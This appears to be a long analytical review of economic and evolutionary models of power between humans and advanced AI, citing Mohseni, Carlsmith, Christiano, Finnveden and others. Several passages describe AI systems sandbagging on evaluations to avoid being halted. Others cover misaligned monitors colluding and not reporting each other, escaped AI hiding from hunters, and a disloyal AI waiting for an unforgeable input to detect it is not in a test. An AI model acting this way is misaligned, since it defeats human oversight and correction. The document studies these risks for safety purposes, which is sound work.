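Human welfare from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are when people control them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them to be equally well off, so x_h is 0.1.

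### When exchange stops working

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0) and gives them resources only in return for their help. That help adds a fraction 1 − θ to its output, so it will never pay more than that. Provided that x_h is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going, an exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − x_h.

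With x_h at 0.1, an AI that could produce 80 per cent as much alone as with human help might give people up to 20 per cent of the resources, which is more than they need. An AI that could produce 95 per cent as much alone would give them at most 5 per cent, leaving them worse off than before AI. Capability doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but could also produce more without it. People could therefore do better with a very capable AI that depended on them than with a weaker one that didn't.

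People may lose out much earlier if the AI bargains well. Suppose human workers and institutions need only 5 per cent of resources to keep going. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them that 5 per cent, or just enough to keep them in the deal if that were more. With s at 10 and δ at 0.5, their welfare would be about 0.39, compared with 0.632 before AI, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them. In Mohseni's main example, where x_h is a third, exchange stops protecting people when the AI is only about 34 per cent independent, whereas the limit under the condition above is 67 per cent.

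Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the price, but never above 1 − θ. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited and its owners would use it where it added the most value. Mohseni agrees that human work would then be worth something, but says it might not be worth as much as people need. By Mohseni's account, Smith also recognises an exception: if energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

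Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI. Even a fully independent AI (θ = 1) may accept terms that leave people above their baseline if γ is greater than x_h. But γ measures those losses as a share of what the AI can produce. Suppose x_h is 0.1 and people could always destroy 5 units of the AI's output. If the AI could produce 10 units, γ would be 0.5, well above x_h. If it could produce 1,000, γ would be 0.005 and the threat would hardly matter.

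Mohseni proves these conditions within the model, but assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable. The assumption about θ seems likely if robots can eventually make chips, build power stations and repair each other. It could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing, in which case exchange might continue to work.

### How much alignment would be enough

Once the AI is fully independent and people can no longer threaten it, they depend on its concern for them. To leave them the share x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of its own goal, to which it gives weight 1 − α. In return people get welfare of 0.632, to which it gives weight α. The AI is better off sharing only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx_h, which means that its alignment must exceed

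κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632).

| Capability κ | Alignment needed if x_h stays at 0.1 | Alignment needed if x_h = 1/κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

If people's needs stay the same while the AI finds increasingly valuable uses for resources, it has to be almost perfectly aligned. If better technology reduces those needs as fast as the AI's capability grows, the required alignment doesn't rise. But people will always need some land, food and energy. If x_h fell to 0.001 and could go no lower, the minimum alignment would still be 0.61 when κ was 1,000 but would reach 0.99 when κ was 100,000.

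The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal. The upward trend doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the AI having what Mohseni calls an insatiable goal. For example, an AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use more resources. An AI that wanted to run a single railway well would need only limited resources, so moderate concern for people might be enough to protect them from it.

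The alignment required depends heavily on this premise. In a test of 16,384 combinations of settings, about 42 per cent required alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, compared with none when that value did not grow. Mohseni warns that these shares depend on the ranges chosen for the settings and are not probabilities.

An AI may also be less aligned than it looks if training taught it to care about a measurement of human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. The less accurately the measurement tracks how people are really doing, the lower the AI's effective alignment. In the model, an AI with alignment of 0.9 and a measurement that is half accurate behaves like one with alignment of about 0.82.

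### Stopping while people still can

Humans might avoid a bad later bargain by stopping the development of more capable and independent AI. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, this peaceful halt replaces Fearon's preventive war. Humans stop if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one. A halt can leave both sides worse off, since AI might have produced enough for everyone to gain. If the AI could commit in advance to a fair split, humans would stop only when no such gain was possible.

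Partial success in alignment could strengthen the case for stopping. In an example where capability rises from 2 to 100, humans make a wasteful halt in 65 per cent of the situations Mohseni tested if the AI has no alignment, and in 86 per cent if its alignment is 0.8. The share rises because a fairly well-aligned AI already treats people well in the first period, so they have more to lose by going on. It falls to 43 per cent at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

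The model assumes that humanity can decide to stop and then keep to its decision. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 covered one kind of training at one company. Rival companies and countries would have to agree to a lasting halt, and each could gain by continuing in secret.

People would also have to know when to stop, and an AI might hide how capable it was. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to a capable AI, and that evaluators catch 30 per cent of those that deliberately do badly on tests. Hiding is then worth 7 on average. If highly capable systems are fairly rare and humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, all highly capable systems will hide their ability whenever they lose less than 7 by doing so. Well-aligned systems would hide too, because they expect to do good if they continue. People could then learn nothing about alignment from test results, and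 Mohseni concludes that catching an AI hiding its ability would not be evidence that its goals were bad.

That conclusion is less secure for AI trained to be honest. A system that cared enough about honesty would lose more by hiding its capability than it could gain, so an AI that cheated would be more likely to have bad goals. Better detection would also help, since hiding would be worth only 1 if evaluators caught 90 per cent of cheats. Mohseni suggests that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone, because that would give every capable AI a reason to hide.

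A group also has leverage only if no other supplier can undercut it. If several identical groups of people can each supply what an AI needs, they will bid against each other until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. If three countries could each make the chips an AI needs, the AI could make them compete for the deal unless they agreed to act together. Lebanon's Christians were in the opposite position, and benefited because stronger parties competed for their support.

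Control of a chokepoint, a supply that the AI can't get elsewhere, may protect only the people who control it. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls such a supply. This elite stays above its baseline until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI isn't aligned at all. Everyone else needs the AI's alignment to be 0.81 to stay above their baseline when the AI is only half independent. The gap arises because Mohseni gave the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Those assumptions are plausible for people with nothing the AI needs, but a government that controlled the chips and answered to its voters could share its advantage with them.

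### Could trade, freedom or law replace alignment?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also expect that advanced AI will have goals people don't want and will compete with people. They propose giving AI systems the basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI could then make many small trades over a long period, and either side would risk losing all the later trades if it attacked. They argue that the gains from trade would far exceed those from war.

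A calculation with invented numbers shows when trade would keep an AI from seizing what people own. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 a year to the AI, and it values each year's trade at 95 per cent of the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If seizing what people own would be worth 10, the AI does better by continuing to trade. If people become less useful and trade falls to 0.25 a year, all future trade is worth only 5, and the AI does better by seizing everything. Mohseni similarly replies that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops depending on people, and points out that Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

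Their proposal could still make the years before that safer, and those years matter if people use them to solve alignment. But property rights could also shorten them. An AI that could own things could buy robots, power stations and chip factories, so the right that gave it a reason to cooperate might also help it reach the point where it no longer needed to. Limiting what AI systems could own would reduce this danger, but it would also make peaceful trade less valuable to them.

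Matthew Barnett (2024) argues for legal freedom on different grounds in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He says that an unaligned AI has a reason to deceive people or escape if they try to control it, and that it would have less to hide if it could pursue its goals openly within the law. He expects such systems to appear before any AI overwhelmingly surpasses humans or could take over the world by force. The mamluk coup gives his argument about control some support, since the officers acted when they feared for their posts.

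Mohseni also attributes to Barnett the view that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they had, because δ would be zero. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources too, and could take these without violence by outbidding people for land and energy. People who want to be able to correct the AI would need it to be somewhat aligned even if its goals were limited, because correction could stop it from achieving those goals. The more effective their oversight, the more the AI would have to care about them to accept it.

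So Barnett's argument is strongest when the AI has modest goals and people want to live well and don't mind losing the final say. That might be acceptable as a form of guardianship, but humans would no longer be sharing power with the AI.

In Mohseni's summary, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for humans and AI to accept the same law than to share values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce that law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's concern for them. If each AI has a built-in commitment to obey the law, that commitment is already a form of alignment.

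A supporter of Hanson could answer that AI systems might need property law to settle disputes among themselves. If seizing human property made every AI's property less secure, they could protect people without caring about them. This seems to be the best hope for an order without alignment, and it is consistent with Mohseni's model, because the heavy losses that deter an AI from conflict could come from other AI systems. However, owners can protect their own property while denying others the same protection. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that Native American nations could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, while American settlers' property remained secure. AI systems could similarly deny humans the protection they give one another.

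### A knife-edge or a corridor

Even if humans and AI reached a fair balance, it might not survive small disturbances. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson discuss a similar problem between states and societies. They argue that liberty lasts where both are strong and each keeps the other in check. A state that gets too far ahead becomes despotic, while a society that gets too far ahead may prevent an effective state from forming. The corridor lies between these outcomes, and in it each side responds to the other's growth by becoming stronger itself. The two can take turns being ahead, as long as neither gets so far ahead that the other gives up.

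A simple calculation separates a corridor from a knife-edge. Suppose an AI's influence exceeds the agreed balance by L points, and this lead grows by a fraction r each year because influence helps it gain more. Suppose also that courts, voters and inspectors can take back up to c points a year. The lead then shrinks if

L < c / r.

If r is 20 per cent and c is 2, any lead below 10 points shrinks. A lead of 8 grows to 9.6, and the institutions then cut it to 7.6. A lead of 12 grows to 14.4, and they can cut it only to 12.4, so it keeps growing. If c is zero, the corridor has no width and even the smallest lead grows.

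Slower growth in the AI's advantage widens the corridor, which is a reason to cap the pace of improvement, as Goldstein suggests. If the advantage grew by 50 per cent a year instead of 20, the corridor would shrink from 10 points to 4. Smaller jumps would also help, because a single new model that gained 12 points could raise the lead from zero to a level where it would never fall back.

Stronger correction also widens the corridor. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people, preserving people's ability to penalize it, and making binding commitments while people can still halt development. Inspectors should come from outside the group of AI systems they inspect, since misaligned systems that spread through the group would otherwise be inspecting each other. Competition might make such systems spread, which is a further problem for any such balance.

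Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor depends on society being able to match the state's growing power. People can learn, organise and hire advisers, but they can't double their mental speed every year. If AI systems kept improving, institutions run by unaided humans would offset a shrinking share of each year's gain in AI power, and the corridor would narrow even if nobody broke a rule. People could use other AI systems to keep up, but the width of the corridor would then depend on whether those systems actually served their interests.

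## Whether competition erodes arrangements that favour humans

People who use AI systems to keep others in check need the systems on their side to keep pace, which may be difficult if serving people uses resources. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources and each earns 10 per cent a year on them. The first group reinvests everything. The second gives a tenth of its income to humans, so it grows by 9 per cent a year. After 100 years the first group has about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after 500 years about 96 times as much.

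Leaving decisions to humans can have the same effect. A company whose AI waits a day for a manager's approval will lose some contracts to a company whose AI answers at once.

The generous group's resources still grow more than 5,000-fold in the first century, and so does its yearly gift to people. The group's falling behind harms people only if resources are limited, so that one group's growth leaves less for the other, or if the larger group can take what the smaller one has. The worry that competition erodes such arrangements also assumes that new AI systems inherit the habits of successful old ones. If people designed each generation afresh, a selfish system's success would have no lasting effect.

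### What exactly loses the competition

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several versions of this worry. The simplest is that AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Carlsmith thinks this is very likely in the long run, but it doesn't follow that human values will lose out too. He gives the example of parents who hire a guard for their children. The guard does the work, but the parents direct it and the children benefit. AI systems could likewise do all the work on people's behalf, although the argument for gradual disempowerment gives reasons to doubt that people would keep directing it.

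Competition may also favour developers who put less work into aligning their AI. A developer can easily measure how often people click on something, but not whether their lives are going well, so those who train AI to pursue clicks may get ahead of those who try to train it to improve people's lives. Better alignment research would reduce this disadvantage.

Competition can also leave every competitor worse off. Two countries in an arms race might both prefer smaller arsenals, and rivals racing to settle space might burn huge amounts of fuel and material to arrive first. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these contests because everyone would gain from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

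He thinks a harder problem is that some values may themselves be a handicap. Even if alignment took no extra resources and rivals avoided all wasteful contests, an agent that cared about people might still grow more slowly than one that didn't.

### Copying the winning strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the main reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could adopt it and would have an extra move. Christiano's assumption is that people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI used to gain influence. An AI with the goal of making paper clips and an AI with the goal of helping people flourish would build the same power stations and defences. They would differ only later, in how they used what they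 had gained.

In the example of the two groups, the generous one could keep up by giving nothing for 500 years, but people alive today can't wait that long. It could instead pay for what they need now and postpone the rest. Suppose each group starts with 100 units, and people need 1 unit a year, an amount that never rises. After t years, the group that supports them has

10 + 90 × 1.1^t

units, compared with 100 × 1.1^t for the other group. Its support takes a tenth of its income in the first year and a shrinking fraction after that, so it never falls more than 10 per cent behind. A fixed cost is therefore much less of a handicap than a gift that rises with income. But people would have to live on a fixed income while the AI systems grew rich, and trust that their own side would still want to share its wealth centuries later.

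Wei Dai objected to Christiano that an AI can't both respect its user's wishes and compete well if the user makes mistakes that a better strategist would avoid. Christiano answered that the AI should follow broad instructions, such as gaining influence the user can later use for any purpose, while keeping the user in control. He also worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If people can't follow what their AI is doing, they may not notice this mistake.

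### When copying fails

Carlsmith lists several reasons why an agent with good values might be unable or unwilling to copy a rival's strategy. It might refuse to lie or steal. The most effective way to organise an economy might involve tyranny or great suffering. An agent that cares about humans has to protect their fragile bodies, while a rival has nothing so vulnerable to defend. A rival might also save money by not checking whether its successors share its goals, spread its values more easily by persuasion, or act sooner because it doesn't stop to consider whether it is making a mistake.

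Carlsmith's most extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and grow as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, whereas an AI that wanted paper clips would rather turn the galaxy into paper clips. People could make an agreement with the paper-clip AI to avoid burning galaxies for speed, but a locust would have no reason to agree.

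Carlsmith admits it is slightly unfair to choose the rival that best suits his argument. Real competition might never produce a locust. But it could still favour AI systems that value growth partly for its own sake over those that value it only as a means. How much they would gain depends on how easy resources are to defend. If whoever reached a star first could easily hold it, a slower competitor would miss out on new stars but keep the ones it already had.

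### When misaligned AI systems spread

Mohseni models a population in which aligned AI systems compete with misaligned ones, and each kind, or variant, grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a, so it keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. It therefore keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread if

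σq < x_a.

Suppose monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned variants then lose an average of 40 per cent of their resources (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so aligned variants can leave humans just under 40 per cent of resources and still grow faster than misaligned ones.

This calculation assumes that detection stays equally good as misaligned variants spread. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too and will not report the others. When misaligned variants make up a share z of the population, the chance of detection falls to q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the chance when every monitor is aligned. The penalty then equals the cost of generosity when

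z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀).

Misaligned variants die out if their share is below this tipping point and take over if it is above. The results below are for σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.8.

| Share left to humans (x_a) | Misaligned share at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

For example, suppose aligned variants leave humans 30 per cent. If a fifth of the population is misaligned, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.3, so misaligned variants decline. If three-tenths is misaligned, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is less than 0.3, so misaligned variants spread.

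Arrangements that give humans more are therefore more fragile. Harsher penalties help. When humans get 30 per cent, taking everything from the variants that monitors catch would raise the tipping point from 0.25 to 0.625. But the model leaves out the possibility that monitors accuse aligned systems by mistake, and harsher penalties would make those mistakes more harmful.

Mohseni also simulated a population of AI systems whose capability rose a thousandfold, with four-fifths of them starting at an alignment of 0.99 or more. When the mix of systems stayed fixed, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level once capability reached about 180 times its starting value. With slow selection among the systems, it did so at about 110 times the starting value, and with fast selection at about 7 times. The exact figures depend on the simulation's settings, including the assumption that monitors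 become less effective as AI improves.

Penalties may be necessary even if every AI system cares about people to some degree. When one system helps people, it also satisfies the others that care about them, so systems that care less leave the giving to those that care more. They then keep more of their resources and grow faster. In a version of Mohseni's model without penalties, one AI that starts with some resources and cares too little is enough to eventually reduce people's welfare to its pre-AI level or below. This need not happen if all the systems care equally, because then they can all give the same fraction of what they have.

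### Could competition produce kindness?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that competition can also create values that people would recognise as their own. He pointed out that human kindness evolved under harsh competition because groups whose members helped one another did better than individuals who fought alone. Anger helped people punish cheats, and curiosity helped them find new ways to live. Competition among AI systems might produce similar traits for similar reasons.

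Millidge also doubts that competition would make every AI the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few separate habitats, yet there are a great many kinds. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising in countering it, which limits its success.

For cooperative values to evolve, he says, agents need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and memories of how others have behaved. They also need to be unable to calculate the best moment for every betrayal, since otherwise they would have no use for a general rule against it. AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember a broken promise indefinitely, and perhaps inspect each other's internal computations before making a deal. But if inspection made cheating impossible, they might cooperate perfectly without developing anything like honour or loyalty.

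The condition of roughly equal power is the main difficulty for humans. AI systems of similar strength might become kind to each other because each could help or harm the rest, but they would have no such reason to be kind to people who could do neither. Humans do care for animals and strangers who will never help them in return. If this care is a by-product of feelings that evolved for dealing with relatives and neighbours, strong competition might remove similar care from AI systems wherever it used up resources.

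Millidge's more practical suggestion is to make as many AI systems as possible at least roughly aligned, so that they can work together against the few that are not. In Mohseni's model, this would work only while the misaligned share stayed below the tipping point.

### Breeding or natural selection

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution in the wild may be the wrong comparison for AI if people decide which systems get copied. They are replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection because AI systems differ, some are more successful than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AI.

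Boudry and Friederich answer that domestication technically meets these conditions too. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. AI developers can also redesign a system in one large step or borrow an idea from a competitor, whereas evolution in the wild works mostly through small inherited changes. Even ruthless competition between companies could therefore favour obedient AI, provided customers want it. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

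Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They find the comparison with domestic animals less reassuring. As Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species.

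Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence because a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its skill doesn't help it resist its owner.

Müller and his co-authors also object that no single breeder is in charge when developers release models for anyone to modify. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, and that their different preferences pulled them in many directions. This is a good reply to the fear that all AI will become selfish in the same way. But one careless developer could still release a harmful model that, unlike a vicious dog, can make a million copies of itself.

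If some AI systems escaped human control, attempts to destroy them could favour those best at hiding, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the escaped ones. He thinks this contest would threaten humanity's existence only if one escaped system improved so fast that nobody had time to respond. The obedient systems would do the same job as Mohseni's monitors, so Boudry's argument also relies on most of the capable AI systems remaining aligned.

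The penalties in Mohseni's model include a developer retiring a misaligned system and a customer abandoning it. Domestication is therefore compatible with the risk of invasion, because good breeding is one way to keep σq above x_a. Breeding protects people only while they control which systems get copied and can recognise the traits they want. Users' ratings of conversations with Claude suggested that they don't always recognise those traits. Carlsmith adds that markets respond to customers in proportion to their money. If AI systems came to own most of the wealth, developers would have more reason to breed AI to suit those systems than to suit people.

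### Turning the pressure off

A single authority could end this competition by deciding which AI systems may exist and how fast they may grow, much as Qin ended the contest among the Chinese states. But it could make a mistake that nobody else was strong enough to correct. Carlsmith compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him, and warns of tyranny and stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like values. A single authority also wouldn't remove all competition, because its own parts might start to multiply for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer.

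Enforceable rules could reduce competitive pressure while leaving several parties in power. If both groups in the example had to give people a tenth of their income, both would grow by 9 per cent and generosity would no longer put either at a disadvantage. But a group that evaded the rule would regain the whole advantage, so inspectors would need access to every large AI system. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN reports that Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". Control that strict would probably end powerful models that anyone can download and modify. People would also have to set up the inspections early, because AI inspectors drawn from a population already past the tipping point would not enforce the rules.

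If resources were abundant, supporting people would take only a small share of them, but AI systems that can copy themselves quickly could multiply until resources were scarce again. Abundance would last only if something limited the copying. Millidge warns that abundance doesn't necessarily preserve good values either, because traits tend to drift at random without competition. People would need another way to keep the values of AI systems from changing, such as regular testing and retraining, and a rival that skipped this work would save time and resources.

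## Whether technological maturity would end the drift

Invention causes much of the pressure on any arrangement between humans and AI. Each new generation of AI is more capable than the last, and competitors who adopt it late lose ground. This pressure would stop at technological maturity, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2013 as coming close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses a weaker definition, under which a civilisation is mature once nobody can invent anything that would cause a large shift in power, even if smaller inventions continue.

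### What maturity would leave in place

Finnveden and colleagues give four main reasons why governments have not lasted. Foreigners intervene, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. New technologies favour new values, as farming favoured hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. And rebellions succeed, either because the regime's own supporters turn on it, as the mamluk officers did, or because the rebels are strong enough to defeat those supporters.

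It is unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because most dictators lose power for some other reason first.

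Technological maturity would remove only the disruption that comes from new technology. A mature civilisation could still have wars, succession crises, coups and citizens who change their minds. The case for permanence therefore depends more on AI than on maturity. Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do all the relevant work at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with enough loyal AI, a dominant coalition could protect itself from all four of these threats before it reached technological maturity.

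### Storing values without errors

An institution that is to pursue the same values for a million years must first preserve them in detail. Its founders might want to preserve democratic elections, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion. Writing is a poor way to preserve the details of such values. People still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about technologies that didn't exist when it was written. An AI could spend years questioning an institution's founders about borderline cases and later judge new cases as they would have. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, later generations could consult the founders themselves.

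Computers can protect this record from random damage by keeping several copies and following the majority. If each of three copies has a chance p of being wrong about some yes-or-no item, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

because at least two of the copies must be wrong. The second column below uses p = 1 per cent. The third adds a 0.1 per cent chance that a common cause corrupts every copy at once.

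| Copies | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if a common cause is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

If errors are independent, a few more copies greatly reduce the risk of failure. Suppose a computer compares the copies once a year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. With five copies, the majority would almost certainly be wrong at least once in a million years, but with eleven the chance would be about 0.04 per cent. If a common cause can corrupt every copy, however, having more than five hardly helps.

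Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events. A meteor that hit a computer, for example, would destroy every copy inside it. They propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that an accident destroys, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could remove them all. This seems right for stored data but is less convincing for the AI systems that have to act on the data, because identical systems in a hundred places could all have the same flaw.

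### Acting on them for a million years

The stored values are useless unless AI systems act on them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI systems need to be only about as capable as humans. They don't have to outperform unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could ban it. They also don't have to share their designers' values exactly, only closely enough. The first two points hold only if the institution has no serious rival, because competition would otherwise force it to use the strongest AI available.

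Even an aligned AI has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. In humans, the only general intelligence we know, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, though engineers may be able to separate an AI's goals from the rest of its thinking. To keep its AI systems' goals from changing, the institution could frequently reset them to a tested state. For difficult decisions, it could start an original copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

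However, the way a new situation is explained to the original AI might influence its ruling. For example, a constitution written before anyone could copy a human mind might say that no AI may overrule a human. Centuries later, somebody makes a million copies of himself and claims a million votes. The original AI has to learn what copied minds are before it can decide whether they count as human, and its answer may depend on who teaches it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies of the AI in different ways and letting them discuss the case. A majority vote would remove random differences between them, but it would not help if the new information pushed them all in the same wrong direction.

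Maturity would make such surprises rarer, because inventors would have stopped producing new kinds of mind. But people could still come up with new religions and new arguments about justice, and the AI would still have to respond to them. A sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that might change its values. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy, technology and social change, which would make it stable but leave it unable to correct its mistakes.

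Testing has limits too, because an AI that wanted to betray the institution could wait for an input its testers could not produce. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product can be practically impossible. If an AI saw the prime factors of a number that nobody knew how to factor, it could conclude that it was not in a test. The institution could supervise any system that received such an input, or study its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but they don't claim to have excluded every possible source.

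### Keeping everyone else from interfering

Natural disasters are the easier threat to deal with. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, people would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding both for a million years. AI would be hardier, because it doesn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun. Complex life on Earth will probably end in 1 to 2 billion years as the sun changes, so an institution would have to settle elsewhere to last longer.

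Human opponents and disloyal AI systems are harder to rule out. If loyal AI did all the essential work, nobody could weaken the institution by going on strike. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Using eight chips per person to watch 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about 7 per cent of 2022 output.

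They doubt that an institution would need so much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about computer security, since a single hack could do more damage in a world that relied on one central system. Extra copies can't protect against this, because one hack could affect them all.

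The argument is about what would be feasible, and its last step depends on a large condition, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Given that, Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to accept complete stagnation could achieve it. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and physical events that affect the whole universe. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20 per cent that this is feasible.

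### From ten years to ten million

An institution would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of holding power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

A calculation with invented risks shows how much the doubling matters. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they have about a 12 per cent chance of keeping it for 20 periods, which add up to more than ten million years because each period is twice as long as the last. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. By contrast, a constant yearly risk, like the one Ciliberti's data on empires suggest, would end almost any regime within a few thousand years.

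It is doubtful that real leaders could keep doubling their security like this. The first periods would also be the most dangerous for them, because they would depend on human soldiers and officials who could still refuse orders. But if MacAskill is right, people could lose control for good decades before anyone built a permanent institution, while the leaders' advantage still seemed temporary.

He therefore prefers the term persistent path-dependence, meaning that events which could easily have gone differently have predictable effects for much of civilisation's future. Finnveden and colleagues similarly define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty, from many possible outcomes for some feature of the future to only a few likely ones. On this definition, an arrangement between humans and AI could still be changing after lock-in, as long as its eventual result was already fairly predictable.

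MacAskill adds other ways today's choices could persist. Leaders might live indefinitely or copy themselves. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. People might also alter their own brains so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. If designers chose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, they could create a population certain never to rebel, which a dictator would not need to watch. This last possibility is a problem for any test that judges an arrangement by popular approval. People in the zookeeper scenario are unhappy, but a zookeeper able to redesign them could make them content.

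MacAskill is not confident that these things will happen. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century.

### Star systems that nobody can conquer

Several powers could also keep what they had if attacking became much harder than defending. In Hirshleifer's model, this would mean that m, the decisiveness of conflict, stayed well below 1. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. At technological maturity, attackers would have no new weapons left to invent, so if defenders had the advantage then, they might keep it.

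Distance is the main reason to expect this in space. In *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that a fleet sent to invade another galaxy has to slow down on arrival, so it must carry fuel for braking. At speeds well below that of light, a rocket's mass before and after braking are related by

mass before / mass after = e^(v/u),

where v is the speed it has to lose and u is the speed of its exhaust. If v is three times u, each tonne that arrives requires about 20 tonnes at the start of braking. If v is six times u, it requires about 400 tonnes. The defender's factories, meanwhile, are already there.

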